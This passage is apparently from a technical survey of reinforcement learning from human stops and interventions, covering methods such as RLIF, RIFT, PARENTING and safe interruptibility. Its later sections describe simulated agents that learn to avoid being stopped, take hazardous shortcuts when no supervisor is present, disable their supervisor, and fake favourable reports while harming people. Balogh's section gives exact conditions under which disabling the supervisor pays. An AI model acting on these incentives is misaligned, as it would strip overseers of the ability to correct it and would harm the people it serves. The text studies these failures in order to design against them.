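A more recent system uses the classifier's prediction to train the agent instead of to block its actions. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand with 16 joints on five tasks, such as picking up a cube and opening a drawer. An operator took control by pressing a foot pedal. A neural network learned from the pedal records to predict the probability that the operator would be in control at the next time step. The robot's training then favoured actions for which this probability was low.

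Yin and colleagues kept the prediction out of the reward because it describes the operator's habits rather than how bad a failure is. Including it in the reward would also have changed the robot's value estimates for every earlier state. As a separate term, it influences which action the robot chooses without changing those estimates, and the designer can switch it off.

The robot succeeded in 85% to 100% of trials, depending on the task, compared with 60% to 83% for a version that learned from takeovers but predicted nothing. By the end of training on the drawer task, the operator controlled 1.8% of the steps instead of 11.3%. The network also predicted other things, such as rewards and the end of a run, so takeover prediction explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers turned off only takeover prediction on two of the tasks, the robot needed the operator for longer.

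The method has no stop model, but the experiment controlled how the supervisor behaved. A single operator followed a fixed rule of pressing the pedal if the hand was about to leave its workspace, had dropped the object, or had visibly lost its grip. This made the labels as consistent as one person could make them. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor learns this operator's threshold and may need recalibration for someone more or less cautious. If it were trained on several people's stops with no input identifying the supervisor, it would predict an average of their habits.

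### Emergency stops from demonstrations

Ainsworth and colleagues' method halts an agent without any record of stops. An expert first performs the task several times. The method needs only the states the expert passed through, which could come from a video, and not the expert's actions. For each state s, it estimates h(s), the probability that the expert enters s at least once during a run. It then removes the states with the lowest probabilities, up to a fixed total, and ends any training run that enters one of them.

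The method comes with a guarantee about reward. If the designer removes only states that the expert never enters, the best policy in the remaining states earns at least as much as the expert. If the expert does sometimes enter the removed states, then

expert's reward − reward of the best remaining policy ≤ H × Σ h(s)

where H is the number of steps in a run, each step earns between 0 and 1, and the sum covers the removed states. If those probabilities add up to 0.01 and a run lasts 100 steps, the loss is at most 1 point out of a possible 100.

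The designer has to estimate h(s) from a limited number of demonstrations, and the guarantee for that estimate is very loose. For a corridor of ten cells and runs of ten steps, the formula requires about 26,500 demonstrations to be 95% sure that estimation errors lower the score by at most 1 point out of 10. In an experiment in a grid world with slippery ice, about ten demonstrations were enough. Removing half the states in that world made learning much faster and hardly reduced the final reward. The method also worked well when the expert was far from perfect.

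None of these results guarantees safety, because the emergency stop halts the agent only after it enters a removed state. If the expert always turns back in cell 9 of the corridor, the stop comes when the agent enters cell 10, which is the hazard. The designer would need a buffer of harmless states around each danger, and the demonstrations do not provide one.

The method also treats unfamiliar states as dangerous. A spare room the expert never needed and a staircase the expert avoided both have h(s) = 0. An agent that never leaves its starting point, however, triggers no stop, because the expert was there too. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest fixing this by using a separate set of states for each time step, or by ending the run when the agent visits a state more often than the expert did.

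They also apply their analysis to a human with a red button, who in effect defines the permitted states by pressing it. The reward guarantee holds only if that person rarely stops the agent in states a good policy needs. A nervous supervisor who presses the button whenever the agent enters a doorway could make the task impossible.

### Blocking actions that are riskier than a backup

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, replace the supervisor with a calculation. The designer supplies a backup policy, such as braking to a halt. For each proposed action, the system estimates the risk of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and the backup policy controls it from then on. It blocks the action if

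risk(s, proposed action) − risk(s, backup action) > margin

and lets the backup policy act instead. The difference on the left is called an advantage. This rule resembles the action-gap stop model, but it compares only danger and ignores task reward. It also stops intervening where intervention is useless. If a car has lost its brakes and the backup policy can't save it, a rule based on total risk would block everything, whereas this one lets the agent try something else.

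Wagener and colleagues prove safety guarantees for training and for use afterwards. If the risk estimates are accurate, the agent's total risk during training exceeds the backup policy's by at most margin / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, a margin of 0.001 adds at most 0.1 to the probability of disaster, but a margin of 0.01 could add 1, so the guarantee no longer limits that probability. Because small risks on individual steps accumulate, the margin has to be tiny when the agent looks far ahead.

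During training, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each blocked action, and the learning algorithm treats the run as over at that point. If the agent learns to do nearly as well as possible under these terms, it will also be nearly as safe as the backup policy once nobody blocks its actions. However, it may miss rewards that lie beyond a blocked action. At γ = 0.99, if the best policy would trigger a block with probability 0.01, the agent loses at most about 2 points out of 100.

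These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The designer already knows which states are unsafe.
- An agent that enters an unsafe state cannot leave it and earns nothing more.
- The backup policy is safe from the starting state, though not necessarily from everywhere else.
- The risk estimates are accurate or err on the high side.
- Wherever the system blocks an action, the agent has another action that it would allow.

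The last assumption can fail when the backup is an external kill switch. Suppose an agent can choose whether to enter the corridor, but can only walk forward once inside. It earns 1 point in each of the first nine cells, and cell 10 is the hazard. The switch halts the agent in cell 9 and deducts 1 point, so entering the corridor is still worth 8 points. The agent therefore learns to enter and walk forward until the switch halts it. If someone then removes the switch, the agent walks into the hazard.

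Something similar probably happened in one of the experiments, where a simulated two-legged runner had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A simple rule blocked actions based on the predicted height one step later. The runner never left the range during training, but it consistently did once the blocking ended. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the rule sometimes left the runner no permitted action. When the rule used predictions several steps ahead instead, the runner stayed safe after the blocking ended.

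The first assumption listed is the most restrictive for an agent trying to learn what a supervisor considers dangerous. The method needs no model of the supervisor because the designer has already specified which states are unsafe, which is what the stops would have revealed. The method could still be useful as a second stage, after the agent has inferred the unsafe states in some other way.

### Handing the timing to a learned system

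Several systems from 2026 automate the decision of when to intervene while a robot is learning. The simplest is AutoSERL, from *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which intervenes based on fixed thresholds for stagnation and for distance from a single demonstration. In experiments where the robot always starts from the same position, AutoSERL turns off after a successful run with fewer than ten interventions.

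*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a trigger that learns from earlier successes and failures. A neural network estimates how close the robot is to finishing its task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate, giving older steps less weight, and multiplies the total by the distance still to go. If we ignore the weighting, a robot that should gain 0.02 per step but stays at 0.4 for five steps has a shortfall of 0.1 and a score of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. When the score is high enough, a recovery policy steers the robot towards a promising state from a previous run.

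On five tasks with a real robot arm, this reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6% and raised the average success rate from 81% to 88%. But the trigger measures lack of progress rather than danger. The same five-step stall at 0.9 would score only 0.01, even though a collision near the end of a task does as much damage as one at the start. Deng and colleagues still rely on a human for rare unsafe failures.

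Their trigger is fixed before the robot starts practising, so it can't adjust as the robot improves. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the intervention system alongside the robot. A scheduler chooses what controls the arm for each short stretch: the robot's own policy, a controller that steers back to a successful demonstration, or a scripted program for the task. The scheduler learns which choice leads to the most task reward, minus a penalty for each use of assistance. Occasionally, the robot's policy must work without automated help, so that the scheduler doesn't keep relying on assistance that is no longer needed.

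| Method | Average success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL (a human makes all the corrections) | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

In a ring-moving task, the robot's own policy was in control 36% of the time at first and 91% by the end, as its success rate rose from 0 to 88%. Learned timing was only part of the reason. When the scheduler chose at random with fixed probabilities, the robot still reached 75% on this task and 80% at folding a towel, compared with 88% and 85% for the full system. Without the scripted program, the robot failed completely at both tasks, and writing such a program already requires solving much of the task.

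The last column of the table counts the steps a human controlled, not the time a human spent watching. UniIntervene++ keeps human takeover as a safety override, so someone still has to watch for danger. The cost formula of Saunders and colleagues measures this watching time. If automated assistance handles the routine failures, the remaining human stops are more likely to concern danger, which makes each one more informative. They also become rare, so collecting enough of them to train a classifier would take far more hours of supervision.

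### Late and inconsistent labels

A classifier that copies stops depends on each stop being matched to the state and action that prompted it. Saunders and colleagues ensured this by slowing the game and letting the supervisor judge each action before it happened. A person supervising a moving robot doesn't have these aids. If every stop arrives two steps late, the classifier learns to block the agent two steps after the mistake. Yin and colleagues' network predicts takeovers one step ahead, which can't make up for a delay of several steps.

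Even a supervisor who reacts without delay can produce contradictory labels by responding to stalled progress, as the people in the *Q-OIL* study did. A robot that has just arrived beside a drawer and one that has been stuck there for ten seconds may be in the same state and propose the same action, yet a supervisor may stop only the one that is stuck. A classifier given only the current state and action has to average the two labels. The designer could add the last few seconds as input, but choosing how many seconds to include requires an assumption about the supervisor.

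Such assumptions also enter through testing, since researchers often develop these methods with simulated supervisors. *Q-OIL* ranked six learning methods by their final success with real people and with three kinds of simulated supervisor. The supervisor that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking as the real people. Supervisors that reacted to bad actions or intervened at random produced rankings that matched less closely. A method that contains no stop model can therefore rank well because of the stop model built into the simulated supervisor.

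People may not even agree on when to intervene. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three annotators the same instructions and asked them to mark where someone should have interrupted a coding agent. They marked 8, 6 and 15 of its 56 actions, and no action was marked by all three. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.047, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This result comes from one run of one agent. The annotators were also judging whether the agent should pause and reconsider, not whether it was dangerous, and people would probably agree more about a clear danger, such as a robot rolling towards a staircase.

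Random inconsistency in a supervisor's stops does less damage to a classifier than to an agent that estimates how harmful each hazard is. Suppose a supervisor misses half of all serious hazards at random and never stops the agent elsewhere. The classifier learns to predict a stop with probability 0.5 at a serious hazard and 0 in safe places, so a threshold of 0.1 still blocks every serious hazard. An agent that estimates harm without accounting for the supervisor's inattention would greatly underestimate how harmful those hazards are. But if the supervisor always overlooks one kind of hazard, such as glass doors, the classifier learns that glass doors are safe. The designer also has to choose the threshold, which determines how cautious the system is.

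Two projects with software agents deal with the labels more directly. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) trains a monitor for coding agents that can let the agent continue, send it back with advice, or pause it and ask a human. The training labels take into account what happened afterwards, including whether the agent could have recovered alone. Labeling in hindsight removes the problem of reaction time, but these labels concern whether the agent finishes its task rather than whether it causes harm. Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict when people would interrupt a web agent, based on each person's style of interaction. Training with this information about the supervisor made the models' predictions 61% to 63% more accurate than without it, and users rated an agent that used the predictions 37% more useful.

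### Dangers that need an early response

Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that the agent could avert at the last moment, which they call "locally avoidable". In Pong, for example, the agent can always move the paddle up just before it enters the forbidden zone. The agent can't always avoid losing a point this way, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent lost points, a supervisor would have to understand the game well enough to recognise the mistake when it happened, and the classifier would have to learn to do the same from yes-or-no labels.

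A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to brake on a dry road and nearly 100 metres on ice. If a supervisor has always stopped the car 20 metres before an obstacle on dry roads, a classifier that copies those stops will also brake at 20 metres on ice. The calculation from Wagener and colleagues would trigger an earlier stop if its risk estimates accounted for the ice, because it checks whether the backup policy could still stop in time. But it needs a definition of what to avoid, in this case hitting the obstacle, and the copied stops don't contain that information.

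## Does an agent that avoids being stopped do what its supervisor wants?

A designer who doesn't want to model the supervisor can also use the stop as the agent's reward signal. Luo and colleagues do this in RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback). The agent receives −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. It has no task reward and no estimate of danger, so its only goal is to avoid interventions.

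Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An agent that copied the driver would learn to brake late. An RLIF agent loses a point for getting into that situation, so it has a reason to avoid it.

In simulation, supervisors of varying skill trained RLIF agents. They could also take over for a few steps after intervening. The table shows the results for the least skilled supervisors. The figures for turning a pen in a robot hand are percentage success rates, and the others are scores where 100 matches a strong reference policy.

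| Task | Supervisor's own level | RLIF, stops follow bad actions | RLIF, random stops | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

When stops followed bad actions, the agents did far better than the supervisors who trained them. HG-DAgger, which copies what the supervisor does after taking over, did much worse. The score of 75 for hopping with random stops is surprising, because random stops contain no information about the task. The score is probably due to the demonstrations that every agent starts with. Every step in the demonstrations has a reward of 0, while the agent's own actions continue to receive random penalties, so the agent gets more reward by behaving as in the demonstrations.

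The supervisor's judgement mattered more than their skill. On the walking task, the agent scored 103 under an unskilled supervisor with excellent judgement, but 34 when the same supervisor judged actions by a much poorer standard.

RLIF also worked with a human operator and a real robot arm. After six rounds and 20 minutes of training, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds on another task, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials. The operator intervened whenever the arm seemed to be doing poorly, so the stops covered the whole task, not just its dangers.

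Luo and colleagues also prove a guarantee for supervisors who usually stop any action that is worse than their own by more than a tolerance δ:

best possible reward − agent's reward ≤ supervisor's shortfall + δ × ε / (1 − γ)

The supervisor's shortfall is how far their actions or the standard they judge by are from the best possible reward, whichever gap is smaller. The number ε is how often the agent's action differs from the supervisor's. At γ = 0.99, an agent can earn at most 100 points. If its action differs from the supervisor's half the time, a tolerance of 0.1 adds 5 points to the possible loss. A tolerance of 2 adds 100 points, so the guarantee no longer rules out any loss. The proof also requires the supervisor to apply the same standard in every state.

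### A lander that stays in the air

Pronovost and colleagues tested RLIF with a supervisor who doesn't meet that last requirement. In the simulated moon landing mentioned earlier, stops come only when the craft descends too fast near the ground. The agent can avoid these stops by landing gently or by never approaching the ground. The RLIF agent learned to stay away from the ground, so it avoided the stops but failed at the task.

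The failure can also be less obvious. In another simulation, a runner trained with RLIF behaved acceptably enough to avoid most stops but ran poorly, bouncing up and down and moving forward slowly.

### The shape of all possible behaviours

Pronovost and colleagues explain these failures with geometry. They describe a policy by its visit frequencies, the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking each action in each state:

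d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

The visit frequencies of a policy add up to 1, so each policy is a point in a space with one dimension per state and action. Together, the points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides. The stop rate is a weighted sum of the visit frequencies:

stop rate = Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

where φ(s, a) is the probability of a stop, as before. A weighted sum like this always reaches its minimum over a polytope on a face, meaning a corner, an edge or a flat side. In the extreme case, the face is the whole polytope.

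Suppose a delivery robot can wait in the lobby, deliver a parcel or crash in each run. The shares of runs it spends on each behaviour add up to 1, so its possible policies form a triangle with one pure behaviour at each corner. If the supervisor stops the robot only for crashing, every policy on the edge between waiting and delivering avoids all stops, including the one where the robot always waits. If the supervisor also stops it for waiting, the only policy that avoids all stops is the one at the delivery corner.

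Informativeness is a measure of how much this matters for the task. Pronovost and colleagues measure it by the largest difference in true reward between two points on the face:

spread = max Σ ( d(s, a) − d′(s, a) ) × r(s, a), over all d and d′ on the face

An agent that avoids every stop can earn less reward than the best policy on the face, but the gap is at most the spread. A small spread therefore means that the stops are highly informative. If a delivery is worth 1 point and waiting is worth nothing, the spread is 1 when the supervisor stops only crashes and 0 when they also stop waiting.

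The agent also has to avoid some actions that the supervisor never stops. If a one-way door leads to a room where a stop is certain, the agent has to avoid going through the door, even though nobody stops it there. Reinforcement learning handles this well because it takes later penalties into account.

RLIF's learning algorithm includes a small bonus for acting randomly, which affects the point it picks on the face. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as this bonus shrinks towards zero, RLIF chooses the most random behaviour that avoids stops. This may partly explain why the lander stays in the air. It can fire its engines in any way without being stopped when it is high up, but has fewer safe options near the ground, so the bonus favours staying high.

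A better selection rule can help with a particular task, but no rule works for every task. Suppose a rule picks one point on a face that contains at least two. At any other point on the face, the agent takes some action in some state either more or less often. If the true reward for that action in that state is +1 when it is more often, or −1 when it is less often, the other point earns more. In the robot example, a rule that always picks delivery fails if the owner wanted a guard for the lobby. The stops are the same whether the owner wants deliveries or a guard, so the agent needs other information about the task.

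### When the task reward is known

In most methods that infer danger, the agent already has a task reward. That reward selects a point on the face, so the stops only have to supply the constraint. A robot that earns 1 point per delivery will deliver parcels, even if the supervisor has never stopped it for waiting. Stops can therefore be very informative about danger even when they are uninformative about the task. Pronovost and colleagues assume that the true reward is unknown, but they note that a designer could add known task information as extra reward terms.

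Under the expected-danger model, a supervisor who knows the agent's policy has some chance of stopping it if it could reach a hazard, and never stops it otherwise. The policies that are never stopped are therefore exactly the safe ones. An agent that maximised its task reward among them wouldn't need to know how cautious the supervisor is, because caution affects how often the supervisor stops dangerous policies but not which policies are dangerous.

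The equivalence fails when the supervisor is wrong about the agent. In the earlier example of a corridor with a side room, a supervisor who believed the agent had a one in ten chance of walking on to the hazard stopped 10% of its safe runs. An agent that refuses to risk any stop would have to stay out of the corridor, even if it had a valuable delivery to make in the side room. If the agent instead inferred danger costs and knew what the supervisor expected, it could attribute those stops to cell 10 and keep using the corridor.

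### Staying close to a prior policy

For tasks with no known reward, Pronovost and colleagues propose Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT). It starts from a prior policy π₀, which usually comes from imitating demonstrations, and penalises the agent both for stops and for departing from that policy:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω × KL(π, π₀) ) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the agent's action probabilities in the current state differ from those of the prior policy, and is 0 when they are the same. The weight ω sets how strongly the agent keeps to the prior policy. In practice the agent doesn't have access to φ, so it receives a reward of −1 whenever a stop occurs, as in RLIF.

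For a single choice, the solution is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp( −φ(a) / ω )

Suppose the delivery robot's prior policy delivers with probability 0.5, waits with probability 0.3 and crashes with probability 0.2, and the supervisor stops every crash. With ω = 0.1, the probability of a crash falls to about 0.00001. Delivering and waiting keep the same ratio, so their probabilities rise to 0.625 and 0.375. RLIF rewards delivering and waiting equally, so its bonus for randomness would give each a probability of about 0.5.

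In their tests, Pronovost and colleagues have the trained agent take its most probable action, so this robot would always deliver. But if its prior policy had preferred waiting, RIFT would have produced a robot that always waits. RIFT removes behaviour that the supervisor stops, and the prior policy determines the rest.

After RIFT training, the agent's stop rate is provably never higher than the prior policy's, and it is lower unless the prior policy already had the lowest possible rate. The proof covers stops, not task reward. If a supervisor wrongly stopped deliveries, RIFT would reduce deliveries too.

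RIFT learned to land the simulated craft under several rules for when the supervisor intervenes. Some rules covered only the craft's horizontal movement, and under these the agent sometimes crashed because it had not learned enough from the stops or the prior policy to avoid doing so. In another test, the rule was so strict that the supervisor would have stopped even the expert whose landings the prior policy imitated. RIFT learned to descend more slowly than the expert and sometimes circled back for a second attempt, which neither the expert nor the prior policy had done.

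Pronovost and colleagues also built a case in which RIFT should fail. They trained a prior policy on the stops alone, so it contained no other information about the task. This policy succeeded almost half the time, and training it further with RIFT made no meaningful difference.

### Late, false and missed stops

The same simulations include supervisors whose stops arrive a fixed number of steps late.

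| Delay in steps | Success rate with RLIF | Success rate with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

RLIF's results vary a lot between training runs, so the difference between 8 and 20 steps means little, but the collapse at 32 steps is clear. RLIF penalises the action just before the stop arrives, and when the stop comes late, that action may have nothing to do with the mistake.

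RIFT's success with stops delayed by 64 steps is good evidence that a decent prior policy protects an agent from misleading stops, but it doesn't show that RIFT can identify which action prompted a late stop. A stop that late gives very little information about which action was at fault, so the prior policy must be supplying most of what the agent needs. Both agents start from the prior policy, but only RIFT loses reward for moving away from it.

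Two further tests added false stops and missed stops.

| Errors by the supervisor | Success rate with RLIF | Success rate with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| False stop in 40% of faultless runs | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| False stop in 80% of faultless runs | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| False stop in 95% of faultless runs | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| False stop in 99% of faultless runs | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 40% of justified stops missed at each step | 0.58 | 0.99 |
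| 80% of justified stops missed at each step | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 99% of justified stops missed at each step | 0.20 | 0.95 |

False stops do more damage to RIFT because they end the run before the agent sees what comes later. If the supervisor nearly always stops a lander during its descent, the agent gets little practice at touching down. At the highest rate of false stops, RIFT loses its advantage over RLIF.

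Missed stops only weaken the average penalty. The test is also easier than it sounds, because the supervisor gets a new chance to stop the agent at every step. If a bad behaviour lasts 100 steps and the supervisor has an independent 99% chance of missing it at each step, there is still a 63% chance of a stop, whereas a person who looks away for the whole run would miss the behaviour entirely.

All the supervisors in these tests were computer programs, and most judged the agent's actions against a policy already trained on the true reward. Pronovost and colleagues used simulated supervisors so they could control exactly when stops occurred. RIFT's performance with human supervisors remains unknown.

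### Is a stop the end of the run?

A run ends when a supervisor stops the agent, but reinforcement learning algorithms distinguish two kinds of ending. In a termination, nothing more could have happened, so the algorithm sets the value of the future to zero. If the situation could have continued after the recording stopped, the ending is a truncation, and the algorithm adds its estimate of the reward still to come.

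An agent that earns 1 point per step at γ = 0.99 can expect about 99 points of discounted future reward. If the designer sets the penalty for a stop at 1 point, the agent loses only that point when the stop is treated as truncation, but about 100 points when it is treated as termination, because it also loses the future reward. Under termination, the designer's penalty hardly matters, and the agent will give up almost any other reward to avoid a stop.

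Pronovost and colleagues showed this with the simulated lander by setting the penalty for a stop to zero, which should have made RIFT leave the prior policy unchanged. When they treated stops as terminations, the agent still learned to avoid them, and its success rate fell sharply. They therefore use truncation, which leaves the agent's estimates unchanged when the penalty is zero.

The effect reverses if the agent loses a point at each step, a penalty designers sometimes use to encourage speed. Its future rewards are then worth −99, and it avoids them by being stopped. Even with a penalty of 1 for the stop, the agent would do better by getting itself stopped as soon as possible.

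A weakness of truncation is that the agent has to estimate the value of continuing from the point where the supervisor stopped it, and it rarely sees what happens there. In the corridor, an agent that the supervisor always stops in cell 9 never learns what cell 10 is like. If it expects 3 points beyond cell 10 and the penalty for a stop is only 1, it will keep trying to get through, whereas termination would make it stay away. Truncation is the better choice if the designer wants to weigh stops against other goals, but termination may be safer if no reward could justify the danger.

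### Avoiding the danger or the supervisor

An RLIF agent receives the same reward for a safe run as for a dangerous run that nobody stops. Luo and colleagues assume that the supervisor's decisions reflect how well the agent is behaving. If so, the agent can reduce stops only by behaving better. But if the agent can affect whether the supervisor notices a problem or can act on it, it can earn as much reward by avoiding the supervisor as by behaving safely.

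Suppose a shortcut through a hazard saves an agent 3 points, but the supervisor, when present, always stops it there, and each stop carries a 10-point penalty. The supervisor is present in half the runs. If the agent can't tell which runs those are, taking the shortcut loses it an average of 5 points in penalties, more than it saves, so it stays away. If it can tell, it scores highest by taking the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent. An agent that has inferred a 10-point penalty for the hazard itself would avoid the shortcut whether or not the supervisor is present, because the danger is the same in both cases, provided it doesn't count the unsupervised runs as evidence of safety.

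Frye and Feige (2019) call this the absent-supervisor problem in *PARENTING*. Their method uses no reward that the agent could lose. When the agent is in an unfamiliar situation, it pauses, proposes two actions and asks its supervisor, the "parent", which is better. The parent can also reject both. The agent always asks the first time it encounters a situation. At the default setting, it asks with probability 0.5 after one earlier question in that situation and 0.25 after two. It later shows the parent pairs of recorded clips of its own behaviour. From the parent's answers, it learns to predict which action the parent would prefer, and acts on that prediction.

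A rejected action doesn't reduce any running total, so the agent gains nothing from the parent's absence. Frye and Feige report that their method solves this problem and several others in small grid worlds built to test for them. The parent in these tests was a program that never made a mistake. The method also learns from comparisons, so stops alone aren't enough. An agent that predicts preferences could still behave badly in the parent's absence if it had never received feedback on such situations.

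### Not learning from interruptions

Frye and Feige list a related problem, unsafe interruptibility, in which an agent learns to avoid interruptions because they reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong addressed this in their 2016 work on safely interruptible agents. Safe interruptibility aims to prevent an agent from learning from interruptions, so that it has no reason to resist them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes safe interruptibility as using the learning rule to keep the off switch out of what the agent values.

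Safe interruptibility conflicts directly with RLIF, whose agent learns only from interruptions. The conflict is less severe for an agent that infers danger. A stop can affect both the agent's estimate of how dangerous a place is and its estimate of how much reward it will earn there, and safe interruptibility mainly concerns the reward estimate. Truncation without a penalty leaves that estimate as it would have been without the stop, and the agent can still use the stop as evidence in a separate estimate of danger.

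An agent that plans with Poletti and colleagues' objective, reward minus estimated danger, can avoid hazards without gaining anything by disabling the stop button, because the objective contains no penalty for stops. But if training treats a stop as termination, the agent loses the rest of its task reward each time it is stopped, and the incentive to avoid the supervisor returns.

The robot in the off-switch game has a reason to keep its switch, since the human's decision protects it from acting on a mistaken estimate. An RLIF agent has no such reason, because its best possible total reward is 0, and it can reach that either by never giving the supervisor cause to stop it or by being free of the supervisor.

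### An agent that can disable its supervisor

Balogh gives a numerical example of the incentive to remove a supervisor. Geoffrey Hinton has proposed that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child, and Balogh studies how an AI could first learn to care. In the simulation, the AI is the child and its supervisor is the mother. People sometimes become thirsty and ask the AI for water, which it has two steps to provide. It earns 3 points for each request it serves in time and a separate reward for each step it spends on a task of its own.

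Balogh compares two ways a supervisor can intervene when the agent proposes a harmful action, such as ignoring a person's request until it is too late. In both, the supervisor steps in and serves the person. A stop also ends the agent's run, so it earns nothing more, whereas a correction lets the agent carry on and keep the reward for its own task.

In one experiment, the agent could also disable the supervisor in one step, ending all further interventions. When the agent's own task was worth 6 points per step, agents trained with stops disabled the supervisor frequently in all five repetitions. For agents trained with corrections, the probability of disabling it rounded to zero.

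The rewards explain the difference. At the discount factor of 0.95, with a request arriving at an idle step with probability 0.5, an agent faced with an urgent request can expect about 104 points if it keeps the supervisor and serves every request. If it disables the supervisor and does nothing but its own task, it can expect 114. Balogh derives the exact condition for when disabling the supervisor pays:

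reward for serving / reward for own task < γ³p / (1 − γ + γp) ≈ 0.82

where p is the probability of a request. With 3 points for serving, the agent gains by disabling the supervisor once its own task pays more than about 3.7 points per step. A corrected agent has no such incentive, because interventions don't interrupt its reward.

This is a poor argument for corrections, because Balogh found that the corrected agents had not learned to serve people. They left the supervisor in place only because the supervisor did the work for them. In a separate comparison without the off switch, agents trained with stops did learn not to ignore requests. That training taught them to behave well under supervision, but it also gave them a reason to end the supervision.

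The result depends on several conditions. The agent earned its own reward until it was stopped, and it could disable the supervisor. Balogh's definition of harm covered the people who asked for water but not the supervisor. The agents also learned from exact calculations in a small, fully known world. The example shows that the incentive can arise and how large the rewards must be for it to arise, but not how often trained robots would act on it.

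One possible remedy, based on Pronovost and colleagues' geometry, is for the supervisor to reliably stop any move towards disabling the button, so that behaviour that includes such a move no longer avoids every stop. This requires the supervisor to recognise the attempt in time. A prior policy based on demonstrations in which nobody touches the button would also give the agent a reason to leave it alone. None of these published experiments tested either remedy.

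In another experiment, Balogh tested agents that could affect what their supervisor found out. One group learned which actions were acceptable from reports of the outcome, and the other from what happened to the person. After training, both groups gained an action that served their own task and always produced a favourable report, even if someone went without water. The agents that had learned from reports used it at almost every step. Their actual rate of harm was 0.264 per step, while the reported rate was zero. The other agents used the action only when it hurt nobody, and their actual rate of harm stayed at 0.012, the lowest possible in that world.

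A stop signal is also a kind of report, since it reflects what the supervisor saw. An agent that learns only from stops is closer to the first group. To learn as the second group did, it would need to observe harm itself. A delivery robot, for example, would need to be able to detect a scratch on a parked car.
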